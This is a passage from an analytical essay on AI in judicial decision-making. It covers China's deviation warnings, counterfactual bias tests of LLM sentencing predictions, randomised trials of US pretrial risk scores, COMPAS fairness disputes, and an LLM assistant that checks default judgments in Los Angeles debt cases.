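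Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must stay "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) presented this as a firm line against unchecked use. The work report Zhang was delivering (Supreme People's Court, 2026) also describes a single national platform that shifts management from supervision after the event to warnings during a case. Zhu (2026), in *2026 Supreme People’s Court Work Report, Part II*, highlights another of Zhang's priorities, the review of cases by senior court leaders. They reviewed 14.2 million cases in 2025, so a deviation warning would reach people who already check judges' work.

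The work report adds that regions using the platform for more than six months had lower appeal rates than the national average. It gives no earlier figures for those regions, so the difference may predate the platform. Fewer appeals could also mean that litigants saw less point in appealing.

Meng and Liu (2026) drafted a stricter guide, *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, for Shenzhen's intermediate court and three research institutions. It covers AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. Under the guide, agents must not offer "judgment suggestions" or produce a conclusion at a single click, and the software should intercept requests for either. The guide does not mention warnings about departures from past judgments, and it is not a national rule, so it would not prevent Shanghai from buying software that suggests sentences. China has no dedicated legislation on such tools, according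 to the University of Oxford's *China*, an inventory of AI in the country's justice system.

### When departing costs more than following

Judges already give reasons for their decisions, so requiring them to explain why they depart from the software's output does not by itself displace them. But a judge who follows the expected sentence has nothing extra to explain, even if that sentence is wrong.

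Suppose a judge wants to depart from the model in 30 of 300 cases a year, and explaining each departure takes two hours. Following the model in the 20 least certain of those cases would save 40 hours. The judge would then give up independent judgment mostly in hard cases, and the software would compare later drafts against a record that includes those 20 sentences.

Appraisals can also discourage judges from departing from the software's recommendation. Fan notes that appraisal results affect judges' grades, bonuses and posts, and argues that a self-interested judge does best by limiting discretion and meeting formal standards. Luo reports that judges start from a recommended outcome and then look for precedents to support it. If this is common, the software has displaced those judges in practice, although they still sign the judgment. Wang (2025), in *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路*, raises the same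 concern about sentencing software in general, and adds that a precisely predicted sentence is not necessarily just.

Liu (2026), in *The Reason-Giving Obligation of Differentiated Judgments and Its Logical Elaboration*, argues that the principle of treating like cases alike is not absolute and that some different results are legitimate. If a judge explains a different result in the judgment, the parties can challenge the explanation. They cannot challenge one given privately to a court president, and a private explanation also gives the president, who may not have heard the evidence, a chance to press for another result.

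Defenders of the warnings can reply that unchecked discretion also harms defendants. Wu Yuhao (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界*, studied nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments on theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences, and found that differences between judges explained 5% to 11% of the variation in sentences. Corruption is also a problem. According to the work report, 1,004 court staff were disciplined in 2025 for abusing their powers over trials and enforcement. A warning makes it harder for a bribed judge to pass an unusually light sentence unnoticed.

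This is a good argument for checking judges, but a weaker one for stopping each unusual draft. A corrupt judge could falsely record that the defendant had surrendered, and the software would then compare the case with the wrong precedents. Supervisors can be corrupt too, and the work report includes a promise to strictly enforce rules against interference in cases.

Wu Yuhao's own proposal, which avoids some of these problems, is to respect the discretion of most judges and examine the few who depart markedly from the collective norm. Most of the judges in the study sentenced close to that norm, and some of the few who departed markedly from it did so for several offences. A court could examine their closed cases, without putting pressure on a judge who is still deciding one.

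### Changing one detail in 1,100 cases

Making sentencing more uniform would not make it fair if the software responded to irrelevant details. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested whether general language models do this in Chinese criminal cases. They took 1,100 judgments from a dataset annotated by legal experts and selected 65 attributes with 161 possible values. For each attribute, they changed the value where the case stated it. They excluded cases where the attribute could matter legally, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

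The attributes fell into four groups:

| | Demographic | Other |
|---|---|---|
| About the crime and the people involved | Defendant's sex, ethnicity and education; victim's age | Date, time and place |
| About the procedure | Judge's age; defence lawyer's gender | Level of court; online broadcast; length of trial |

Hu and colleagues describe the result as 177,100 unique sets of case facts, which is 1,100 multiplied by 161. The variety therefore comes from changing details, not from a large number of different crimes. They tested 16 Chinese and American models. The main analysis used 15 of them at a temperature of 0, which makes a model's output least random.

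The first measure was inconsistency, the share of cases in which changing an attribute changed the sentence. It averaged more than 15%, though the paper also gives a figure of around 18%. Part of this may be noise, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Running each unaltered case twice would show how much is noise.

The second measure, bias, requires sentences to shift in a consistent direction. Hu and colleagues used a regression that compares each case only with other versions of itself:

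ln(sentence in months + 1) = case effect + attribute effect + error

An attribute effect of 0.05 means a sentence about 5% longer. Each model had 96 effects to test, so at the 10% significance level about 10 would appear significant by chance. Fourteen of the 15 models had significantly more significant effects than chance would explain. The calculation treats the tests as independent, although they reuse the same cases, so it may overstate the certainty of this result.

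The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, and the victim's age in only one. Where the defendant's sex or household registration had an effect, women generally got shorter sentences and rural defendants tended to get longer ones, which matches earlier research on human courts. Demographic details produced more bias than other details, and procedural details produced slightly more than details of the crime. The level of the court was among the most influential details, perhaps because higher courts hear more serious cases and the models had learned the association.

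Some models also responded to attributes that Chinese judgments rarely mention, such as sexual orientation. They probably learned these biases from other text, so removing identities from court records would not have prevented them.

The third measure, unequal inaccuracy, is whether predictions are further from the real sentence for some groups than for others. A model can be biased without being unequally inaccurate. In the paper's invented example, the real sentence is 150 months for both men and women, and a model predicts 100 for men and 200 for women, so it is wrong by 50 months for each group. Fourteen of the 15 models showed significant unequal inaccuracy.

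The second and third measures overlap in practice because the models were so often too harsh. Their predictions were wrong by about 65 months on average, or 219% of the real sentence. A prediction cannot be more than 100% too low, so many predictions must have been far too long to produce that average. If a court gave 10 months and a model predicted 30, a detail that raised the prediction to 33 would increase both the predicted sentence and the error by three months.

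### Why more accurate models looked more biased

More accurate models tended to show more bias. Hu and colleagues suggest that models which learn the patterns in real judgments also learn the courts' prejudices. In the European comparison by Mekky and colleagues, the weakest models similarly had the best fairness scores.

In a comparison of 12 models, raising the temperature to 1, which makes outputs more random, increased inconsistency and reduced the number of attributes with statistically significant bias. But randomness can hide a bias without removing it, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose rural defendants get three extra months on average. With a standard error of one month, the bias is clearly significant. If noisier output doubles the standard error, the bias is no longer significant, but rural defendants still get three extra months on average, and every defendant's sentence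 depends more on chance.

The same problem could explain part of the link between accuracy and bias. If more accurate models also give more consistent answers, their biases are easier to detect. Comparing the size of the effects in months, instead of counting how many are statistically significant, would help to show whether their biases are also larger.

A model's size, release date and country of origin had no significant effect on bias, although larger models may have been less consistent. With only 16 models, a correlation had to be about 0.5 or stronger to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could have missed a moderate improvement in newer models. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step before answering. The one DeepSeek reasoning model tested was not significantly fairer, but that is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late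 2026. Hu and colleagues released a toolkit that lets others repeat the test.

### From language models to court software

These results do not show that the 206 system or Shanghai's new sentencing tool is biased. Hu and colleagues tested general models working alone, did not systematically test the effect of adding retrieved legal material, and did not involve judges who could correct the output. A sentencing calculator that uses only a fixed list of factors cannot respond to the defence lawyer's gender.

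It can still use proxies. The employment history in the 206 system could partly reveal wealth or a rural background. Irrelevant details can also reach the judge directly. Shanghai's tender specifies a screen that shows a defendant's sex and ethnicity, along with an analysis of the person's credit and past petitions to the authorities.

A court could apply the same method to its own software by copying 1,000 closed files, changing one irrelevant detail in each, and recording whether the suggested sentence or the list of similar cases changes. It should also submit the same draft judgment with both versions of each file. If a lenient draft triggered a warning for a rural defendant but not for an urban one, the warnings would put pressure on judges to sentence rural defendants more harshly, even if no judge intended to.

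## Pretrial risk scores in American courts: what judges do with a prediction

American courts have given judges risk scores for more than twenty years. These scores estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Unlike the text-based systems described so far, they do not predict how a court will decide. But researchers have measured how judges respond to them in real cases, sometimes through randomised trials.

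### How a score reaches the judge

Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) soon after an arrest, when a judge decides how the defendant will await trial. Its inputs are the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history, and it does not use race or gender. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A local formula turns these into a recommendation.

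*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how pretrial risk scores were used in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff looked up the defendant's record, calculated the scores and gave the judge a printout. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or past. The judge was free to ignore the recommendation, and could release the defendant on a signature bond, a written promise to return, or require a cash deposit.

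A hearing reported by PBS Wisconsin shows how a score can influence a decision. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash from a man accused of attacking his fiancée, and the defence asked for a signature bond. The presiding official called it "a close call" and followed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in choosing the signature bond.

Pretrial risk scores are only moderately accurate. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who goes on to offend has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that found values from 0.64 to 0.73.

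### The Dane County trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County gave the judge a printout with the risk score only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in order of arrival, so chance effectively determined which cases had a score. The first analyses covered 1,891 people.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations, which they could calculate even for cases where the judge had not seen one. The judge's decisions matched the recommendations in 75.5% of cases with the printout and 69.9% without it, so the printout raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, which is close to the rate for cases where the judge never saw them.

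The printout made the judge more likely to decide as the score recommended. When the score recommended cash bail, the judge required cash in 52% of cases with the printout and 43% without it. When it recommended release, the figures were 11% and 15%. These changes cancelled out, so about 25% of defendants in each group had to pay.

It is harder to measure whether the decisions improved. If the judge requires cash, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done after release on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoided this problem by using the random assignment of cases to be decided with or without the score. For example, if each group had 1,000 defendants, of whom 700 would stay out of trouble if released, the judge might release 560 of those 700 without the score and 580 with it. The number required to post cash unnecessarily would then fall from 140 to 120. Researchers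 do not know the figure of 700, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. They can count the 560 and the 580, and the difference shows that the score prevented 20 unnecessary bail decisions.

In the real data, the score did not significantly change the rate of mistakes, overall or among white, non-white, male or female defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no sign that seeing the score made the judge better at recognising when to reject it.

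Following the score in every case would probably have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions did, particularly for non-white defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues also put Llama 3, a general language model, in the judge's place and found it too harsh as well. But they gave it only the inputs to the PSA, without the police account or the lawyers' arguments, so the result is weak evidence of how a newer model would do with a full case file.

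The first analysis by Imai and colleagues found little effect on racial differences but suggested that the score had widened the gap between men and women. Their published counts give these shares of defendants who had to pay cash bail:

| | Score not shown | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white women | 21% (17 of 81) | 8% (6 of 73) |
| White women | 21% (24 of 115) | 21% (27 of 131) |
| Non-white men | 29% (105 of 366) | 30% (110 of 368) |
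| White men | 24% (92 of 381) | 27% (100 of 376) |

The only large change is among non-white women. It depends on a few cases, and with four groups to compare, one such difference could arise by chance.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports final results showing modest changes in decisions but no change in racial fairness, missed court dates or days in jail. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. The share of all defendants linked to a new crime was almost the same with the score (28%) as without it (27%).

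Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If bail has so little effect, even perfect predictions could not have prevented much crime through bail decisions. Before these results were available, the county planned to print scores for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, according to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

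### The same score before stricter judges

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report on a second randomised trial of the PSA, with 9,855 cases from four counties in Utah. The judges made the first bail decision without a hearing. They read the charges, a police account of a paragraph or two and any criminal records they chose to look up. They also saw the score in cases assigned to receive it. This is closer to a judge reading a predicted outcome alongside a case file than the Dane County hearings were.

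The published figures for the two trials allow a direct comparison:

| | Dane County, score not shown | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score not shown | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Judge rejected a recommendation to release | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| Judge released despite a recommendation not to | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |

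The Utah judges were much stricter than the score, whereas the Dane County judge was more lenient. Yet the score had about the same influence in both places: judges who saw it agreed with it about six points more often than judges who did not. A court that looked only at how often judges agreed with the score would wrongly conclude that the Dane County judge relied on it heavily and the Utah judges much less.

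The score did not clearly improve outcomes in Utah either. The figures imply that about 17% of defendants whose judges saw the score were linked to a new crime within two years, compared with about 16% of those whose judges did not, a difference so small that it could be due to chance.

Imai and colleagues argue that a judge needs to know whether requiring bail would change a defendant's behavior, whereas a risk score estimates only what the defendant will do if released without bail. Bail would be useless for a defendant who would stay out of trouble without it or reoffend despite it, and it could make another more likely to offend. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that compare the likely results of each decision, but they have not built one for courts to use.

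### Why Virginia's judges overrode the score

Virginia's courts began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, to keep low-risk non-violent offenders out of prison and allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off. They were much alike except for the recommendation their judges received. Non-violent offenders who just qualified as low-risk were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

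Judges still gave an alternative to jail or prison to fewer than half of the non-violent offenders for whom the system recommended one. To measure the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after the system began. Sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high ones, but total incarceration of non-violent offenders did not change. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

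Age explains much of this. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score. But judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. After the scores were introduced, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by four percentage points relative to older defendants. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the later version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Judges who overrode the score were therefore often pursuing a lawful aim that the score did not account for.

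Race is a less defensible reason for overriding a score. Judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the system increased racial disparities across the state, but they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Disparities increased in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges treated Black and white defendants with the same score differently.

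Another study of Virginia, covering more than 50,000 drug, fraud and theft convictions, is more favourable to the scores. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, the recommendations made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. This is consistent with Stevenson and Doleac, who also found shorter sentences for low-risk offenders but longer ones for others. About 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge and the software both favoured an alternative punishment, compared with about 26% when only the software did. The judges who disagreed with the software may have noticed dangers that the score missed, so the gap does not prove that they were wrong.

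### Following advice for protection

Judges may follow a score even if it contains no new information. Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in only some cases. Recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. If judges would have been lenient in 50 of 100 such cases without the advice, they would be lenient in 65 to 70 with it and still reject it in the other 30 to 35.

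Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces the blame judges face for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the official system also recommended release. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that they suffer more for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have. This might explain why sentences for sex offenders in Virginia fell on average after risk scores were introduced, even though their scores could only authorise longer sentences. A low score may have protected judges who wanted to be lenient.

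Advice that protects judges from blame can have good results if fear of criticism was making them too harsh. But the judge is then responding to who will be blamed rather than to the evidence in the case. A prediction of how courts would rule could give the same protection, since a judge could defend an unpopular ruling by saying most courts would have done the same.

In one version of the paper, Albright (2023) also found that Kentucky's lenient recommendations increased the gap between Black and white defendants' chances of lenient bail, even when their risk scores were identical. Albright connects this to differences in how far judges followed the advice.

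Such a gap can grow even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose two judges each hear 100 similar cases and are lenient in half of them. The first judge has 80 white and 20 Black defendants, and the second has 20 white and 80 Black defendants. If the first judge follows the new recommendations and becomes lenient in 70% of cases, while the second ignores them, the share of white defendants who receive lenient bail will rise from 50% to 66%, but the share of Black defendants will rise only from 50% to 54%.

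### Which overrides improve decisions

Wider research also suggests that risk scores have small effects on average. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending after courts adopted risk scores. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so this evidence is weak. In a laboratory experiment, members of the public changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing a score.

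Some judges improve on the software's recommendations when they override them, according to a study of 62 bail judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also discuss. These judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the software were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such addresses did not predict misconduct well. The number of judges is small, but the results suggest that information outside the score helps good judges and misleads others.

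Another bail study, by Kleinberg and colleagues, is more encouraging for court judgment prediction. Judges often treated high-risk defendants as low-risk if their current charge was minor, and low-risk defendants as high-risk if it was serious. The researchers trained one model to predict crime and another to predict the judges' own decisions. In simulations, even decisions based on the second model reduced crime more than the judges' decisions did, perhaps because the model learned their general approach without their inconsistencies in individual cases. This lends some support to Bhupatiraju and colleagues' proposal to show judges predictions of their own decisions.

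But such a simulation assumes that the model makes the decision. In Virginia, judges with other aims rejected much of the advice, and Stevenson and Doleac think that some of the apparent mistakes judges made in earlier research were also deliberate choices in pursuit of other aims. They also conclude that a score is unlikely to change policy unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from it. The Chinese deviation warnings described above come closer to such a penalty, but they also bring courts closer to displacing judges.

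### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

COMPAS, the commercial risk score at issue in *State v. Loomis*, became the centre of a dispute about what makes a prediction fair. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) traces the dispute to 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. The developer of COMPAS and other critics of the analysis replied that comparing these error rates is misleading when the groups have different rates of recorded reoffending.

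Both sides can be right about the same figures. Suppose a score labels 50 of 100 people in group A and 30 of 100 in group B as high risk, and 60% of those labelled in each group reoffend. The label is then equally reliable for both groups. If 50 people in group A and 30 in group B reoffend in total, the score also identifies 60% of reoffenders in each group. But it wrongly labels 20 of the 50 people in group A who do not reoffend (40%), compared with 12 of 70 in group B (17%). This is the same conflict described earlier for appeals, where equal error rates made favourable predictions less reliable for one group.

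Cofone and Khern-am-nuai question the arrest records behind such calculations. If heavier policing partly explains one group's higher rearrest rate, a fairness correction that makes a model less accurate at predicting arrests may not make it worse at predicting actual crime. They also report that models like COMPAS can amplify the racial bias in their training data.

### Why a trial can miss over-reliance

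Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the evidence so far should ease fears of automation bias. That is a fair reading of the average effects, but judges could still rely too heavily on scores in close cases or under other conditions. Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that an experiment's design can affect how judges respond to a score.

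The Dane County judge saw scores in only half of the cases. People like to apply the same method consistently, so a judge might ignore information that is often missing. In one of Raji and Liu's models, the chance that a judge follows the next recommendation is:

J = b + f(share of earlier cases in which the judge saw a score)

Here b is the judge's basic willingness to follow the software, and f increases with exposure. In the simplest version, the judge follows the score only after seeing it in more than a certain share of cases. If that threshold is 60%, an experiment that shows the judge scores in half of the cases will find no effect, but the judge will follow every recommendation once the court adopts the system fully.

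Raji and Liu write that judges may also stop responding if they get too many high-risk warnings, or lose trust after seeing the software make mistakes. They add that a judge might learn from the printouts and apply the same reasoning to cases without them, which would make the two groups more alike and cause the trial to underestimate the score's influence.

These are models of how judges might behave, and evidence from Virginia gives some reason to doubt the first. Scoring there was official policy, not a partial trial, yet judges appeared to rely on the scores less over time. A better experiment would vary how often judges see scores, giving some judges scores in a quarter of their cases, others in half and others in all. It would also need many judges. According to Raji and Liu, the Dane County results analysed by Imai and colleagues came from one judge, so even a large number of cases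 cannot show how judges in general respond.

### What carries over to predicted judgments

The studies show that judges can follow a prediction in some cases and reject it in others, for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Neither a right to override the software nor a high override rate shows by itself that the judge is deciding. A judge might have 100 cases, of which 80 seem clear and 20 are close. Suppose the judge rejects the software's advice in 30 of the clear cases but follows it in all 20 close ones, as the official did at the hearing in Dane County. The override rate is then 30%, but the software's advice has determined the outcome of every case in which the judge was unsure.

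Judges might follow predicted judgments more readily than risk scores. A risk score estimates only one factor in a decision, so the judge must still decide how much risk to accept and whether other considerations, such as youth, matter more. A predicted judgment would already cover those choices. A model trained on past sentences would also reflect judges' leniency toward young defendants, so judges would often not need to override it on account of youth, the main lawful reason for overriding Virginia's score. Some disagreement with risk scores may therefore result from what the scores predict rather than from judges' independence.

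Other differences might make judges more sceptical. A judge can check the nine inputs to the PSA against a defendant's record in a few minutes, but cannot easily check how a language model reached its prediction from a long file. Judges are also experts in deciding cases, and may trust their own reading of the law more than their ability to forecast crime.

Testing a language model without a judge cannot settle this. The Llama 3 experiment and Posner and Saran's test of GPT-4o both put the model in the judge's place, so they did not measure what a judge would do with its advice. A court could find out by withholding predictions in a random share of cases, as suggested earlier, and having each judge record beforehand how close the case seemed. If the predictions changed few decisions overall but most of the close ones, judges would be deferring to them in the cases that most needed their own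 judgment.

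## Checking default judgments: assistance with legal requirements instead of outcomes

Risk scores and predicted judgments give a judge a forecast. Software can also do the narrower job of checking whether a file contains what the law requires before a court may rule. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tests one such tool, the Default Assistant, on debt cases from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County.

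A default judgment is an order a court makes when the defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. In a California debt case, the plaintiff must wait at least 30 days after serving the papers before asking for one, according to California Courts' *What to expect if you default in a debt case*. With a judgment, the plaintiff may be able to take money from the defendant's wages or bank account.

Only 6% of defendants in Los Angeles debt cases respond, so there is rarely anyone to point out a mistake. Court staff review up to 30,000 requests for default judgment a year and spend about four minutes on each, although the files in the study averaged 55 pages.

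### Why the paperwork needs checking

The study covers lawsuits by debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from lenders and try to collect them. According to *More Paper in California* (Aneja, Byeon and colleagues, 2024), debt buyers typically receive a spreadsheet of names, balances and dates with few original documents. Errors can build up with each resale, so a buyer may sue the wrong person, ask for the wrong amount or sue too late.

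Since 2014, California has required debt buyers to support their claims with business records and a sworn declaration. Under the statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the court "shall not enter a default judgment" if a buyer has not complied. Courts have not always enforced this rule. Aneja and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which almost one in four default judgments lacked the minimum documents.

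Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted judgment. In 4%, a major defect should have prevented any judgment. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32%, the buyer should have had to correct its paperwork first. If the 4% rate held for all 30,000 requests, the court would enter about 1,200 unjustified judgments a year, but that estimate rests on only seven or eight cases.

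For the audit, three law students independently checked each case against written guidelines, and their majority view was used as the correct answer. In most judgment prediction datasets, the correct answer is the court's own decision. The students sometimes disagreed, particularly about the balance owed, so some of the recorded defects may be matters of opinion.

### From a page in the file to a recommendation

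The guidelines and the Default Assistant cover the same seven requirements:

| Requirement | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|
| Consistency | The buyer asks for no more than it claimed in the original complaint |
| Agreement to the debt | The complaint includes a contract or a statement showing use of the account |
| Sworn declaration | Someone with personal knowledge of the records has signed under penalty of perjury |
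| Balance | Sworn evidence supports the amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt |
| Last payment | Sworn evidence supports the date, and the buyer sued within four years of it |
| Address | Sworn evidence supports the debtor's last known address |
| Chain of title | Sworn evidence traces every sale of the debt since the lender wrote it off |

The software converts the file to text and splits each requirement into smaller questions. For each question, it retrieves the 4 or 10 pages that seem most relevant. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out quotations and tables from those pages. The software looks for each one in the original file, corrects its wording to match, and discards any it can't find. The model then writes its recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation that cites the remaining quotations.

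In one example, the question is whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment. The recommendation is "Satisfied", with a quotation from page 2 of the complaint that gives the date as December 4, 2022. The reviewer can open that page, see the sentence highlighted and record a decision.

### What the law students did with it

The researchers tested the tool with 66 law students, not court staff. The students trained for 80 minutes and were then randomly assigned to work with or without the Default Assistant. Both groups used the same checklist and had up to 10 minutes per case. The results cover 204 reviews from each group, or 408 in total. If 66 students had each reviewed 12 cases, there would be 792 reviews, and the paper does not account for the rest.

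Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement (about 94% instead of 88%) and took 26% less time:

| Requirement | Reviews with a defect | Accuracy without tool | Accuracy with tool | Tool alone | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment | 32 | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
| Address | 19 | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
| Consistency | 18 | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |
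| Balance | 14 | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Chain of title | 6 | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| Agreement to the debt | 0 | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |

The accuracy gains for last payment, address and balance are statistically significant, and so are all the time savings except those for chain of title and agreement to the debt.

Accuracy is as misleading here as it was for the Swiss appeals. Only 89 of the 1,428 requirements in these reviews were defective, so a reviewer who accepted all of them would also be 94% accurate.

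The paper's precision and recall figures are more informative, and imply that students without the tool found 67 of the 89 defects and wrongly rejected about 145 valid requirements. Students with it found 75 defects and wrongly rejected about 77 valid requirements. Most of the improvement was a drop in false alarms, which mainly helps debt buyers with sound claims. Six of the eight extra defects were requests for more than the complaint had claimed. Each group found only three of the six defects in the chain of title, and such a defect can mean that the plaintiff does not own the debt.

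The effect on court staff could be quite different. The court had not rejected any of 92 sampled requests for failing these requirements, although six had major defects. Reviewers who almost never reject a request raise few false alarms, so assistance could improve their work mainly by helping them find the many defects they miss.

The tool may not save the court much time either. Going by the reported savings, students with the tool still spent a little over four minutes per case, about as long as court staff spend now. Experienced staff might be faster with the tool, but it is more likely to help them review cases more thoroughly in the same time.

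Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports that the tool can cut errors by 53% and time by 33%. Those percentages were the best statistically significant results for single requirements in an earlier draft, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026). Across all seven requirements, the figures in the later version work out to about 45% fewer errors and 26% less time.

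### When the recommendation was wrong

Worledge and colleagues also compared the two groups on the requirements that the Default Assistant got wrong. Students who saw a wrong recommendation usually overruled it. But students without the tool got slightly more of these requirements right, so the wrong recommendations misled some students.

When the recommendation was correct, students usually accepted it and avoided mistakes that the other group made. These gains outweighed the losses, partly because the tool was right about 93% of the time. If the tool became less accurate, for example because debt buyers changed the format of their documents, the gains might no longer outweigh the losses.

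The researchers chose quotations because earlier studies had found that free-form explanations can make people rely more on wrong advice, while verifiable evidence can make them rely on it less. Their experiment does not test this, because it had no group that saw recommendations without quotations. The paper also doesn't report how often students opened the cited pages. Students who overruled a wrong recommendation may have done so because they checked the quotation or because they had read the file themselves.

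### Swapping the defendants' names

To test for bias, the researchers replaced the defendant's name throughout the files of 155 cases. They ran the Default Assistant on each case eight times, with names typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White women and men. They compared its accuracy between women and men and between each pair of racial groups. The largest difference, between female and male names, was 0.0076, or fewer than eight requirements in every thousand.

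The researchers used an equivalence test to check whether the tool treats the groups alike. An ordinary significance test, which starts by assuming no difference, could not establish this, because it can miss a real difference when there is too little data. The researchers instead assumed that accuracy was at least two percentage points higher for one group, and checked whether the results were unlikely enough under that assumption to reject it. They then did the same for the other group. When both assumptions can be rejected, any remaining difference is probably smaller than two points.

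All seven comparisons passed, although the one between Asian and Hispanic names barely did, with a p-value of 0.047 against a limit of 0.05. The two-point margin is fairly generous for a tool that is wrong about 7% of the time, but the observed differences were well within it.

This is better evidence than the ILDC paper offered, but equal accuracy can hide different kinds of error. Suppose the tool makes 30 mistakes for each of two equal-sized groups, overlooking defects for one and raising false alarms for the other. Its accuracy would be the same for both, but only the first group would face judgments that the court should have refused. The paper does not report how often a new name changed a recommendation, or in which direction.

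The swap also left proxies such as addresses in the file, and purchases may suggest a person's religion or country of origin. Worledge and colleagues say researchers still need to test addresses and transaction patterns. They ran the test on the software alone, so it does not show whether seeing the name changes how reviewers treat the recommendations.

A name swap also cannot detect unfairness in who reaches this stage. The Journalist's Resource describes a 2024 paper that found Black and Hispanic borrowers were 52% more likely than white and Asian borrowers to have a debt judgment against them, after accounting for income, credit scores and overdue debt. Even if a reviewing tool missed the same share of defects for everyone, Black and Hispanic borrowers would bear more of the resulting errors.

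### Why a requirement is easier to check than a prediction

Suppose the file lists the last payment as December 4, 2022, and the buyer sued in March 2024. In seconds, a reviewer can open the cited page, confirm the date and see that less than four years had passed. The answer does not depend on how the model found the page.

If the software instead gave an 80% probability that the court would grant the request, the reviewer could not check that figure against any page in the file. Bex and Prakken object that the reviewer would have to study the case to know whether to trust such a prediction, and here that means working through the same requirements. The explanation method used with ILDC would not solve this problem, because the sentences it selects do not necessarily prove anything the law requires.

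Outcome prediction would also miss this court's mistakes. All 188 audited cases, including those with major defects, ended in judgment for the debt buyer, so a model trained on these decisions would learn to predict that result every time.

In *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* (2026), the California judge Karin Schwartz argues that default review suits AI because much of it consists of structured questions, such as whether a document is present or whether amounts match. Schwartz wants AI tools to standardise the review without standardising the judgment.

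That separation is not complete. The law forbids a default judgment when a debt buyer has not complied, so seven "Satisfied" marks come close to a recommendation to grant the request. The checklist also builds in an interpretation of the law. Several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter approach to hearsay, and if they adopt it, staff would have to revise the software as well as their own practice. Schwartz warns that a court-wide tool can repeat a mistake far more consistently than a single judge would. But reviewers can see which requirement a recommendation concerns and challenge it, which they could not do with a single probability.

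### Absent defendants and unread pages

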